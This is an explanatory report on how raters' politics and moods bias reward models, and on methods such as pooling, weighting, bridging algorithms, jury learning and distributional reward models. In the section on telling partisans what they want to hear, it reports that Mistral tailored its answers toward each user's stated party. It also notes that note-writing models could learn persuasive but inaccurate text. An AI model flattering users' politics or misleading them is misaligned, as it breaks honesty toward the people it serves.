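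ChatGPT's audience is probably much more mixed. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) found that 44% of American adults used ChatGPT, 8% Grok and 6% Claude. Since 49% used any chatbot, about nine in ten chatbot users used ChatGPT, so its users can't differ much politically from chatbot users in general. Political sorting is more likely to matter for smaller chatbots.

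### Could feedback drive chatbots apart?

If a chatbot with a slightly conservative audience learned from that audience's feedback votes, it might become more conservative and attract still more conservatives. Törnberg and colleagues call this a centrifugal alignment spiral. It could happen only if people chose models partly by politics, models learned lasting differences from their own audiences, and users noticed and responded to those differences.

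They simulated the process with 5,000 users and four models, each with a political position from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The users formed two equal groups centred on −0.4 and 0.4, while the models all started near zero. In each of 100 rounds, users tended to choose models close to their own position. Each model then moved according to this rule:

new position = z + η(f − z) − λz

Here z is the model's current position, f is the average feedback from its audience, and η is how strongly the model learns from that feedback. λ is the strength of a pull back toward the centre, which represents a developer's efforts to keep the model neutral. In the main simulation, η was 0.05 and λ was 0.01. A model at 0.05 whose audience feedback averaged 0.20 would move to 0.057.

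The models drifted apart and their audiences became more politically distinct. Which model ended up furthest left or right depended mostly on small differences at the start; the correlation between starting and final positions was 0.97. When the researchers shuffled the feedback among users, so that models no longer learned from their own audiences, the drift largely disappeared. Pooling all users' feedback also suppressed the drift, while users' tendency to stay with the same model strengthened it.

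Whether the spiral starts depends heavily on α, which measures how strongly political distance affects users' choices. When the models are still close together, a model at z attracts an audience with an average position of roughly 0.4αz. It moves further out only if that audience pulls it outward more strongly than λ pulls it back, which requires:

0.4α > 1 + λ/η

With the main settings, α has to exceed about 3, and the researchers used 4. With the stronger central pull they also tested (λ = 0.05), α would have to exceed 5, which fits their finding that this setting dampened the drift.

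The human experiment doesn't show whether the real value of α is above 3, because it didn't measure how far apart people thought the models were politically. If one model seemed 0.1 closer to a user's politics than the other, the 20-point gap would imply an α of about 4, and the models would drift apart. If it seemed 0.2 closer, α would be about 2, and they would not. Under the same two assumptions, the 10-point gap implies an α of about 2 or 1, which is also too low. In a borderline case, a strong tendency to stay with the same model could still make the models drift apart.

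The simulation also assumes that every user gives feedback and that this feedback pulls the model toward that user's position. Real users rarely give feedback. If they prefer unslanted answers, as both parties did in Hall's research, even a politically one-sided audience might pull a model toward neutrality.

The largest gap in the evidence is whether users would respond to differences that feedback had produced. People chose between Grok and Claude, which differ in many ways, including their owners and reputations. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), 88.8% of liberals chose a left-leaning fact-checking bot and 64.2% of conservatives chose a right-leaning one. People clearly can choose a bot that matches their politics when the difference is deliberate, but the researchers created that difference by restricting the bots' web sources, not through user feedback.

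Differences created by feedback may be harder to notice. Even with the 90–10 split, the trained copies ended up only about 0.02 to 0.05 apart on average, less than the 0.1 or 0.2 the researchers assumed when estimating α. Further rounds of training might widen the gap. Törnberg and colleagues propose letting people choose between the Democratic-trained and Republican-trained copies without knowing which is which.

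A single chatbot might also keep both Democrats and Republicans as users by adapting its answers to each person. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026), a preliminary study of 160 ChatGPT users before the 2026 midterm elections, found that turning on the chatbot's memory moved its answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's political side. Democrats and Republicans could then ask the same question, get slightly different answers, and both press thumbs-up.

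## Does pooling or balancing raters solve the problem?

Recruiting raters evenly from both parties stops a reward model from depending on which party's supporters a developer hired. But the model may match neither party's preferences, and balancing by party doesn't correct for a mood or workload that affects all the raters.

Suppose 80% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans prefer answer A to answer B. The developer pools their labels into one training set. The table shows the score gap that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for different pools.

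| Raters | Prefer A | Score gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|
| All Democrats | 80% | 1.39 |
| 90% Democrats, 10% Republicans | 75% | 1.10 |
| Half and half | 55% | 0.20 |
| 10% Democrats, 90% Republicans | 35% | −0.62 |
| All Republicans | 30% | −0.85 |

With lopsided recruitment, the reward model could clearly favour either answer. With an even pool, the score gap is always about 0.20, apart from chance variation. A gap that small makes raters look nearly indifferent, although most Democrats wanted A and most Republicans wanted B. A reward model that gives each answer a single score can't distinguish this dispute from a pair of answers on which 55% of each party chose A.

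Later training can turn A's narrow lead into a large one. In the ideal case with a λ of 0.1, a language model that wrote each answer half the time before this training would write A 88% of the time afterward, even though 70% of Republicans prefer B. Avoiding this requires methods that keep the groups' views distinct.

### Pooling feedback between models

Törnberg and colleagues tested whether pooling raters would stop models trained for politically different audiences from diverging. They repeated their experiment with Democratic-trained and Republican-trained copies of a very small Qwen model, but replaced a growing share of each copy's simulated raters with ones drawn from the whole survey population.

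| Share of raters from the whole population | Questions the two copies answered differently |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

The disagreement fell roughly in line with the share of feedback still separate, so even partial pooling helped. The average political gap between the copies' answers also fell, from 5.7 points to 0.9, though it rose slightly at the last step. The researchers trained only one pair of copies at each level of pooling, so small irregularities may be due to chance.

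This test measures whether the copies agree with each other, not whether Democrats or Republicans like their answers. Two copies trained on the same all-Republican pool would probably agree just as closely. The shared pool also followed the make-up of the survey population, which may not be evenly split between the parties.

A company can pool feedback across its own models, but pooling it across Grok and Claude would require competitors to share data. Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared reference datasets and independent audits, but acknowledge that companies want to protect their data and cater to their existing users.

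### Balanced crowds and news accuracy

Balancing raters has a clearer benefit when the question has a correct answer. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, studied 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for fact-checking. In the study, 1,128 Americans each rated the accuracy of 20 articles from the headline and opening lines, while three professional fact-checkers researched the full articles.

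The fact-checkers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with each other. Among participants who could see an article's publisher, the average rating of eight people from a politically balanced crowd had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average. With 22 people, it rose to 0.66. Comparing these figures with 0.62 slightly favors the crowd, because averaging the fact-checkers' ratings removes some of their individual differences. The 22-person crowd's correlation with a single fact-checker would be roughly 0.57.

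Crowds of Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than crowds of Republicans did, but not significantly more than balanced crowds did. Including Republicans therefore did little to reduce agreement, and it makes the verdict harder to dismiss as one party's opinion. Judging crowds by this agreement assumes that the fact-checkers are right, which many Republicans doubt.

Opposite errors cancel in a balanced crowd only if they are the same size. If an article deserves 50 out of 100, and Democrats give it 60 while Republicans give it 40, the average is correct. If Democrats give it 55 and Republicans 35, the average is 45, which is too low. Balance also can't correct a mistake that both parties make. And when two answers take opposite sides on the death penalty, there may be no correct score.

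Later research supports using crowds, with some cautions. *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* (Martel, Allen and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence that they can help find false claims. *Fake News Detection via Wisdom of Synthetic & Representative Crowds* (2024) considers eight ways of combining ratings. Some give Democrats and Republicans equal weight, while others use a statistical model to estimate what a representative crowd would have said.

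Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, asked 1,344 American liberals and conservatives to judge 20 politically sensitive statements. Rewarding accuracy did little to overcome partisan belief in unfamiliar claims. Paying raters to be accurate may therefore not get them to set their politics aside, and a developer may need both liberal and conservative raters even for factual questions.

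### Requiring agreement across the divide

A developer could look for answers that both sides accept instead of averaging their ratings. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, works this way. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. According to X, it shows a note publicly if enough contributors with different points of view rate it helpful. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar rule, under which people who have disagreed about earlier notes must agree on a new one.

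X's system originally required 84% of a note's ratings to be helpful, so one political camp could publish a note alone if it supplied enough of the ratings. In 2022 the company replaced this rule with an algorithm that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe under the feature's former name. It predicts each rating as:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall tendency to rate notes helpful and i_u is the rater's own leniency. The algorithm infers each rater's viewpoint, f_u, and each note's, f_n, from who tends to agree with whom, without data on party affiliation. The term i_n measures how helpful people find the note after allowing for viewpoint and leniency, and it largely determines whether X publishes the note.

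Suppose 80% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans find note A helpful, while 60% of each party find note C helpful. If 90% of raters are Democrats, A leads C by 75% to 60%. If we ignore leniency and place Democrats at +1 and Republicans at −1, then for A, i_n + f_n = 0.8 and i_n − f_n = 0.3, so i_n is 0.55 and f_n is 0.25. For C, i_n is 0.60 and f_n is zero. Ranking the notes by i_n therefore puts C ahead, even with the same raters.

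With real data, the algorithm has to estimate where the middle lies. If it puts zero closer to the larger camp, that camp regains some of its advantage.

In this simple case, A's score of 0.55 equals its average in an even pool. Balancing the parties requires agreement between them only because the bar for publication is high. If a note needed an evenly weighted average of 85%, at least 70% of each party would have to find it helpful, because the other party's share can't exceed 100%.

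Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter (now X), found that people with different politics considered the selected notes more helpful than those chosen by the 84% rule. In a later study, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) had ten evaluators judge 160 notes from before and after the change. The later notes scored higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Raters also split less cleanly into two camps after the change, although they judged each other's notes more negatively. Other changes on the platform could explain some of these differences.

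### What an agreement rule leaves out

Requiring agreement leaves many notes undecided. Bertani and colleagues cite figures showing that only about 13% of posts with at least one proposed note have a note shown publicly. Those notes appear on average 26 hours after the post, when much of the sharing is over. A developer who kept only the preference pairs on which both parties agreed would discard many pairs about political disputes. The reward model would still have to score answers about those disputes, with little evidence of what either party wanted.

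People can also agree on an answer that is dull or wrong. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose training language models to write notes that would earn a high i_n. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a note, and the developer would combine those predictions into one score. They warn that the language model might settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, or learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes. An accurate note that one side refused to accept would earn a low reward.

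AI-written notes can already appeal to raters with different politics. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), centrist raters gave them positive ratings about 10 percentage points more often than human-written notes. The advantage was smaller among left-leaning raters and smallest among right-leaning ones. According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), people still decide which notes X displays, including AI-written ones.

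The rule may also change how people rate. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) explains that people who mark a note helpful may receive negative feedback if the system later classifies it as unhelpful. This gives them a reason to guess what others will say instead of reporting their own view. If a developer gave preference raters the same kind of feedback, the raters' labels might agree more without becoming more informative.

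Agreement between left and right can also hide other divisions. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the Community Notes formula to 212.9 million ratings and found that one dimension was not enough to describe raters' viewpoints. A second dimension, which they interpret as trust in institutions, was largely independent of left-right politics.

They then looked at heavily rated notes that barely divided left and right. X had published 71.5% of the notes that also caused little division on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most division on it. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. Still, a preference pool with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could consist almost entirely of people who trust public health agencies, and checking the party balance would not reveal this.

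An agreement rule also needs enough raters. X publishes a smaller share of notes in some less widely used languages, but Andreou and Sirivianos found that this is mostly because those notes receive few ratings. When they held the number of ratings per note constant, the publication rate for Greek rose from 7.76% to 11.68%, slightly above the global rate of 10.85%.

### Quotas and weights

Developers can make a pool of raters resemble a chosen population by setting quotas for how many labels to collect from each group, or by weighting the labels after collecting them. A label's weight is its group's share of the target population divided by its group's share of the labels.

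If 900 Democrats and 100 Republicans each label the pair once and the target is an even split, each Democrat's label gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each Republican's gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. In the opening example, these weights lower the preference for A from 75% to 55%, just as recruiting equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans would.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise because more of the result depends on fewer people. The number of equally weighted raters that would give the same precision is usually approximated as the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. The table shows this number for 1,000 raters and an even target.

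| Republicans among 1,000 raters | One Republican's influence relative to one Democrat's | Equivalent number of raters |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 300 | 2.3 | 840 |
| 100 | 9 | 360 |
| 10 | 99 | 40 |

With only ten Republicans, each has as much influence as 50 average raters. If one of them is in a bad mood after a sleepless night, the labels affected count for 5% of the result. Weighting also assumes that the Republicans who signed up resemble those who didn't. If the ten are unusually young or moderate, giving them more weight won't make them represent older or more partisan Republicans.

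Quotas avoid these large weights, but they have to cover the right groups. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, with quotas for age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant talked to two unnamed models side by side and said which was better. The researchers then weighted the results to match census data.

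Raters' age affected model rankings more than their politics did. Among 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked second among British adults under 35 but tenth among those 55 and over. Politics might have mattered more if participants had not chosen their own topics. Even so, a developer who balanced raters only by party could get a ranking that depended heavily on age.

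Balancing several characteristics at once produces very small groups. Three age groups, four ethnic groups and three political groups make 36 combinations, some of which are hard to recruit. Petrova and colleagues instead estimated an overall score for each model, plus separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics. This uses the data efficiently, but it assumes that the effect of one characteristic doesn't depend on the others. It would miss a pattern like the one in Maurer and colleagues' hate speech data, where age had opposite effects among liberals and conservatives.

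The American and British censuses don't record which party people support, so developers need election results or surveys to decide how many Republicans or Labour supporters a rater pool should contain.

### Moods that all the raters share

Balancing raters by party addresses a trait, but it won't remove the effect of a passing state that affects everyone. Suppose a heavy workload makes all raters 5 percentage points more likely to choose A. The share choosing A rises from 80% to 85% among Democrats and from 30% to 35% among Republicans, so an even pool gives 60% instead of 55%. The score gap doubles from 0.20 to about 0.41. The pooled share would shift by the same 5 points with any other mix of the two parties.

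Balancing raters by party may fail even when the state affects only one party. If Republicans are angry after losing an election and their preference for A falls from 30% to 20%, the average preference for A in an evenly split pool falls from 55% to 50%. The Democrats' labels would cancel this shift only if they moved equally far the other way.

Spreading the work over different times, places and vendors can reduce these effects. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's model, the overall shift equals the share of labels affected times the size of the change. If only one of five equally large vendors overworks its raters, a 5-point change in their labels shifts the pool by 1 point. If an election affects one month of a ten-month project, a 5-point change during that month shifts the total by half a point.

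Using more vendors also makes the estimate more precise if raters at the same vendor tend to judge alike. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, 1,000 raters in five groups give an estimate as precise as one from about 48 independent raters. Splitting the 1,000 evenly among ten vendors would raise the equivalent number to about 92.

Spreading work out dilutes the effect of a temporary condition, but it can't remove conditions that are permanent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite reports that low pay, high volumes of work and limited support are common across data work, so changing vendors may not get a developer raters who aren't under strain. Hiring in more countries changes raters' traits as well as their states. For instance, people in different cultures may disagree about how openly an answer should express sympathy, even when none of them is under stress.

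### Whose preferences should count?

Before setting quotas or weights, a developer has to choose a target population, such as the adults of one country, the product's users, or everyone the model might affect. In the opening example, 55% prefer A when the parties are evenly split. If the target is a user base that is 60% Republican and 40% Democratic, the two answers tie. If it is 70% Republican, 55% prefer B. All three results can accurately reflect the same raters' opinions, weighted for different populations.

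Recruiting equal numbers of raters from each party may seem neutral in the United States, where the two main parties are similar in size. In a country where one party has 60% support and another has 10%, equal numbers would give each supporter of the small party six times the influence of a supporter of the large one. Recruiting in proportion to support would let the large party's raters outvote the small party's on almost every pair of responses on which the two groups disagree.

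Developers who don't decide whose opinions a reward model should reflect still end up favoring some groups. Elle found that public reward models consistently matched some groups' opinions better than others'. Törnberg and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't leave this decision to market share, engineering convenience or whichever users give the most feedback. They call for transparent procedures, independent oversight and public participation.

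Even a pool of raters that exactly matches the population can give a minority little influence over answers that mainly affect its members. Allen and colleagues raise a similar concern about majorities endorsing falsehoods over the objections of marginalised groups. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of its members but only 30% of everyone else prefer the less insulting of two answers about the group. In a representative pool, only 36% of raters would prefer that answer, so the reward model would learn to favour the other one. Collecting more labels would measure the 36% more precisely, but would not settle whether the group's preferences should count for more.

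## Does modelling disagreement work better than averaging it?

Modelling disagreement predicts individual raters' labels much better than averaging does, and it can show a developer which answers divide them. Its advantage is smaller when the developer needs only one overall verdict. The main methods can't distinguish a lasting political view from a bad mood unless someone has recorded the rater's state.

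A politically balanced pool of raters can make a dispute between the parties look like a near tie. Researchers have tried to keep the disagreement visible by predicting each rater's label, assembling juries of predicted raters, predicting a spread of scores, training for the worst-off group and giving each person separate scores. The first two methods came from work on hateful and toxic posts, and the other three are for language model answers.

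### One output per rater

Majority voting can produce inconsistent labels even when every annotator applies a steady standard. Suppose two posts contain the same insult, and different annotators label each post. If most of the first group call their post hateful and most of the second group don't, a model trained on the majority labels gets both labels for the same insult.

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) train a model to predict each annotator's label separately. A shared part of the model turns each post into numbers that represent its content, and a small separate layer for each annotator predicts whether that person would call the post hateful. Each layer learns only from its own annotator's labels, while the shared part learns from everyone's. To get a single verdict, the researchers take the majority of the predicted labels.

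They tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each usually labelled by three annotators from a pool of 18. The F1 score, which is higher when a model finds more of the hateful posts and flags fewer harmless ones, was 59.5 out of 100 for the model with separate outputs and 57.3 for one trained on majority labels. Training a separate model for each annotator gave only 53.5, probably because each model had too few posts to learn from.

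Separate outputs need many labels per person. The Gab annotators averaged about 4,800 each. In a dataset of emotions in Reddit posts, some of the 82 annotators had given fewer than 100 labels, and separate outputs beat training on the majority label for only two of six emotions. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, separate outputs did better on four of the six, but the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

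The method has a clearer advantage in estimating disagreement. If the 18 predicted labels split ten to eight, real annotators will probably disagree too. The split among predicted labels tracked actual disagreement better than standard measures of a model's confidence. *ACTOR* (2023) similarly reports that separate outputs were about as good at predicting the majority label and much better at estimating disagreement. But a developer who only wants to know which items are divisive may not need separate outputs, because a model that Davani and colleagues trained to predict the amount of disagreement directly did about as well.

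A model with one output per annotator has no output for a new person. It also works less well when each person has given few labels. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) tests a compromise that groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group, so each model has more labels to learn from.

### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets a developer choose whose predicted judgements count. The study used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people on a scale from 0 to 4. Most of the 17,280 annotators had rated only 20 comments, so the model's predictions for each person also had to draw on ratings from similar people. The model combines representations of the comment, the individual annotator and the groups the annotator belongs to, such as those based on gender, race and political affiliation.

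The developer then fills 12 seats, for example with six men and six women. The system draws matching people from the dataset, predicts how each would rate the comment and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and reports the median result. It can also search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the verdict.

A standard model that gave every annotator the same prediction missed individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. Adding information about annotators' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding information about each individual reduced it further to 0.61. Group membership therefore accounted for less than a third of the improvement. Among racial groups, the error fell most for Black annotators, from 1.12 to 0.65.

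Jury learning also predicted the average rating of ten actual annotators more accurately, with an error of 0.27 compared with 0.41 for the standard model. That comparison favours jury learning because its input identified the ten people who had rated the comment.

When 18 online moderators chose their own juries, the verdict changed on 14% of comments. The share of non-White members on their juries was 2.9 times the share in the dataset. The choice of jury therefore matters, but this result doesn't establish which jury is right.

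### Predicting a spread of scores

The next method works with ordinary preference labels and doesn't require raters' identities. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input. Its examples include the rater's identity and the day of the week, and mood would also count.

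They prove that, with enough data, standard training ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the alternatives. This reflects how many people prefer an answer but not how strongly. Their example is a chatbot for college applicants that might mention Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income American students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grants, while the other 20% gain 10 points. Mentioning the grants has an average benefit of 1.2 points (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1), but the answer that does so wins only 20% of comparisons against one that doesn't, so the reward model gives it the lower score.

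Borda counts also give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. A partisan could help her favourite answer by always voting against its strongest rival, even when she likes the rival better than the other answer on the screen.

The researchers' alternative predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. One version describes the range with a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ. The probability that a rater prefers A is then:

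P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. The other version assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores.

They tested both on an Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The reward model's input didn't include which standard applied to each pair. With the mean-and-spread version, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores after training on the helpfulness labels alone, 77% after training on the harmlessness labels alone, and 53% after training on both. The drop showed that the labels depended on information missing from the model's input.

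A developer can use the spread to train more cautiously, by optimising a low point in the range instead of the mean. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a standard reward model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. The version with fixed scores did so 32.1% of the time when the researchers used its mean, and 13.4% when they used the score at the first percentile. With the first-percentile score, its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

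The same caution would count against a political answer that delights one party and angers the other. It might also favour bland answers, as an agreement rule can. It wouldn't correct for a mood that all the raters share, because such a mood can shift the whole range without widening it.

Preference labels alone also can't determine the size of the spread. If 55% of raters prefer A, the mean scores of A and B might be 0.13 apart with a combined spread of 1, or 1.3 apart with a combined spread of 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding two rough quality labels to each answer, one for whether it meets a low threshold and one for whether it meets a high threshold.

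Suppose the low bar is at 0 and the high bar is at 1. If an answer has an 84% chance of clearing the low bar and a 50% chance of clearing the high one, its mean is 1 and its spread is 1. If a second answer has chances of 69% and 50%, its mean is also 1 but its spread is 2, so it is more divisive.

Fang and colleagues report better reward models, and better language models trained with them, on four datasets with divided preferences. They say a 2025 study by Frick found that a mean-and-spread model performed about as well as Bradley-Terry, so the extra labels may explain the improvement. However, those labels came from other reward models and AI judges, so it is unclear how closely the predicted spreads match disagreement among people.

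A mean and a spread also describe two opposing camps badly. If Democrats would score an answer 2 and Republicans −2, the model's curve peaks at 0, a score nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) presents a model that can predict several peaks. In a comparison with repeated human ratings, disagreement often formed clusters or opposing camps, and the model predicted several peaks more often for answers on which people disagreed more. The peaks aren't labelled by party, though, so two of them could represent two parties or two ideas of what "helpful" means.

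### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) argues that a single reward model can't align a language model with groups whose preferences differ. It uses a separate reward model for each group, then trains the language model to raise the average score of the lowest-scoring group.

Suppose answer A scores 1.0 with Democrats and 0.2 with Republicans, while answer C scores 0.5 with both. In an evenly split pool, A has the higher average (0.6 against 0.5). Training for the worst-off group favours C, because C's lowest score is 0.5 and A's is 0.2. In principle, it favours C however few Republicans are in the pool.

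*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) tested the method and found that the trained model's answers scored worse with the minority as its share of the data fell. A reward model for a small group has few labels to learn from, so the paper proposes learning features that the groups share. *MPO* (2025) adds that training can become unstable when the groups' aims compete, and that training several reward models takes a lot of compute.

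Preference labels also can't establish which group is worst off. Adding ten points to every score in the Republican reward model would leave its predicted preferences unchanged, but Democrats would then almost always appear worst off. The developer has to decide how to put the groups' scores on a common scale.

### Scores for each person

A personalised reward model predicts what a particular person would prefer. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) does this without training a whole model per rater. It learns a few scoring functions that all raters share, and a rater's score for an answer is an average of the shared scores, using that rater's own weights. The developer can then choose a jury from these personal reward models.

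Suppose one reward function scores warmth and the other scores detail. Answer A gets 2 for warmth and 0 for detail, while B gets 0 for warmth and 1 for detail. A rater who gives warmth a weight of 0.7 and detail a weight of 0.3 scores A at 1.4 and B at 0.3, which gives a 75% chance that she prefers A. For a rater with the weights reversed, the scores are 0.6 and 0.7, and the chance is 48%. The training data must show which rater gave each label, but each rater only has to provide enough labels to estimate a few weights.

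Predicting individual preferences remains difficult. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses pairs of answers that are equally good in general, but only one meets a particular user's needs. The leading reward models it tested struggled to pick that one. Language models trained or guided by higher-scoring reward models tended to give better answers, so the weakness is likely to affect users.

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that reward models trained to judge personalised answers correlated with human ratings at only about 0.3, similar to strong AI judges. The ratings themselves may be part of the problem, since even trained annotators agreed only moderately. The paper argues that, ideally, users should judge the answers written for them.

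### What happened when researchers kept every rating?

Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling disagreement in their ratings of answers about gender. They had 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 answers, about three per answer. They again trained seven language models with DPO and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this time scoring toxicity from 0 to 1. The table shows the average reduction in toxicity compared with the models before DPO. It also shows how many labels each method would leave before answers are paired, because the paper does not list the final training set sizes.

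| Method | Labels left | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| Take one person's rating | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | about 260 | 0.039 |

The paper emphasises that keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did, but keeping every rating also supplied about three times as many training labels. Averaging, the second-best method, combined all the ratings into one label per answer and so did not preserve the disagreement. It did almost as well as keeping every rating, and the paper treats the two as comparable.

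Majority voting may have done badly because there was often no majority. If three people choose "strongly disagree", "neutral" and "agree" on a five-point scale, there is a three-way tie, which the researchers broke at random. The average of those ratings falls near the middle. Random tie-breaking could explain why majority voting did only slightly better than taking one person's rating.

The result for unanimous answers is even harder to interpret. Raters disagreed on about 85% of answers, so this method discarded most of the data. The small reduction could come from the loss of disagreement, the loss of data or both.

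Keeping every rating also doesn't model disagreement, because the examples DPO trains on don't identify the raters. If two people rate the same answers in opposite ways, DPO trains on two contradictory examples and learns a compromise between them. The experiment therefore mostly compares ways of averaging, some of which discard more information than others.

A fairer test would use the same number of training pairs for every method. It would also measure whether the original raters preferred the resulting answers, because a less toxic model doesn't necessarily match their preferences better.

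### Is there a real opinion to model?

Some disagreement comes from raters who are careless or have no view, and a model that preserves all disagreement will preserve this too. Suppose 100 raters would all prefer answer A if they read carefully, but 40 click at random. A wins about 80% of the time, and a model that predicts a spread of scores will predict a dissenting minority that doesn't exist. The problem could be large, given how often the crowd workers in *Consistency is Key* contradicted their own earlier labels.

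Predicting each rater's choices separately can help identify careless raters. A careless rater's choices don't depend on the content, so with enough labels her predicted preferences should stay near 50% on every pair, and the developer can give her less weight. A rater without an opinion will produce similar predictions, but ignoring her choices loses little information.

Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to check that raters have stable preferences before personalising a model to them. They don't think developers should exclude every inconsistent rater. Someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference that is worth learning. Personalisation may suit raters with different values, but if raters disagree about what "helpful" means, developers should rewrite the question.

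Another problem for group-based methods is that party or race predicts an individual's labels poorly, as Orlikowski and colleagues and the jury-learning results both show. A developer who treats every Republican as the average Republican will often be wrong. Jury learning avoids some of this by using groups to choose the jurors but predicting each juror's vote individually. Worst-off-group training needs only a group's average score, which can differ between parties even when individuals vary a lot. That average still hides minorities within each group.

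### Telling partisans what they want to hear

A model that learns what each person prefers may learn to flatter each person's politics. In an exploratory test, Törnberg and colleagues told models each user's party. This changed about a fifth of Mistral's answers but very few of Qwen's. On average, Mistral's answers moved toward the stated party's views. Its answers to Democrats and Republicans differed politically by about 5 to 8 points, more than the 2 to 5 points between the separately trained partisan copies in the main experiment.

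Qwen's answers showed almost no average shift, and GPT-OSS's results depended on the prompt's wording. When the researchers trained separate copies of each model for each party, Mistral's copies had diverged least and Qwen's most. Törnberg and colleagues suggest that a model might adapt to politics in one way instead of the other, but they trained each model only once for this test.

If personalisation kept Democrats and Republicans on the same chatbot, the political split would be harder to see because it would happen in private conversations. People might also choose a chatbot that suits their politics and then get answers tailored further in the same direction.

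The simulated raters in this test always favoured their own party's most popular option. If real raters prefer unslanted answers, as they did in Hall's research, a personalised model might learn to give neutral answers to raters from both parties. A developer could also personalise only some qualities, such as tone and length, and use one shared score for factual accuracy and political balance.

### A bad week or a lasting preference?

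A model that learns each rater's habits can encode a temporary state as a lasting trait. If a rater gives all her labels during a stressful week, the model has no other data on her and will encode the effects of the stress as her preferences. The model needs separate terms for the rater, the session and the items she judged.

Suppose stress might draw raters toward comforting answers. The Bradley-Terry formula can include this by replacing the score gap r_A − r_B with:

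r_A − r_B + (u + v) × d

Here u is the rater's lasting preference for comforting answers, and v is the extra preference in one session. The value of d is 1 if only answer A is comforting, −1 if only B is, and 0 if the answers don't differ in comfort. The scores r_A and r_B describe the answers as a typical rater would see them in a typical session.

A hypothetical rater works for one stressful week, which counts as a single session. She chooses the comforting answer 65% of the time on pairs that other raters split evenly, which is a pull of 0.62 on the Bradley-Terry scale. The table shows how three models would explain this pull.

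| Terms in the model | Lasting pull | Temporary pull | Predicted choice of comforting answers in an ordinary week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item and rater | 0.62 | none | 65% |
| Item, rater and session | 0.31 | 0.31 | 58% |
| Item, rater, session and recorded strain | 0 | 0.62 | 50% |

The second row assumes that raters differ from one another as much as one rater differs between sessions. With only one session, the model can't separate these two kinds of difference, so it attributes half of the pull to each. More sessions would improve the estimate. The third row assumes that the developer recorded the strain, and that other raters who worked in both strained and ordinary weeks showed the same 0.62 change. All three rows assume that she labelled enough pairs that chance has little effect.

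The item scores also keep the model from mistaking an effect of the prompts for a bias in the rater. If that week's prompts were mostly about bereavement, unstrained raters might also have chosen the comforting answers 65% of the time. The answers' scores would then account for the choices, and the model would estimate that this rater had no unusual preference for comforting answers.

To estimate all this, a developer needs rater identities, session times, several sessions from many of the raters, and pairs that more than one rater has judged. Ali and colleagues included separate terms in their statistical analysis for each participant and for each of the five instructions used to generate the answers (one was to write as a Republican voter), but not for individual answers. Each participant rated only five answers, all in a single survey, so the analysis could not separate how a person usually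 rates from the effect of their mood that day.

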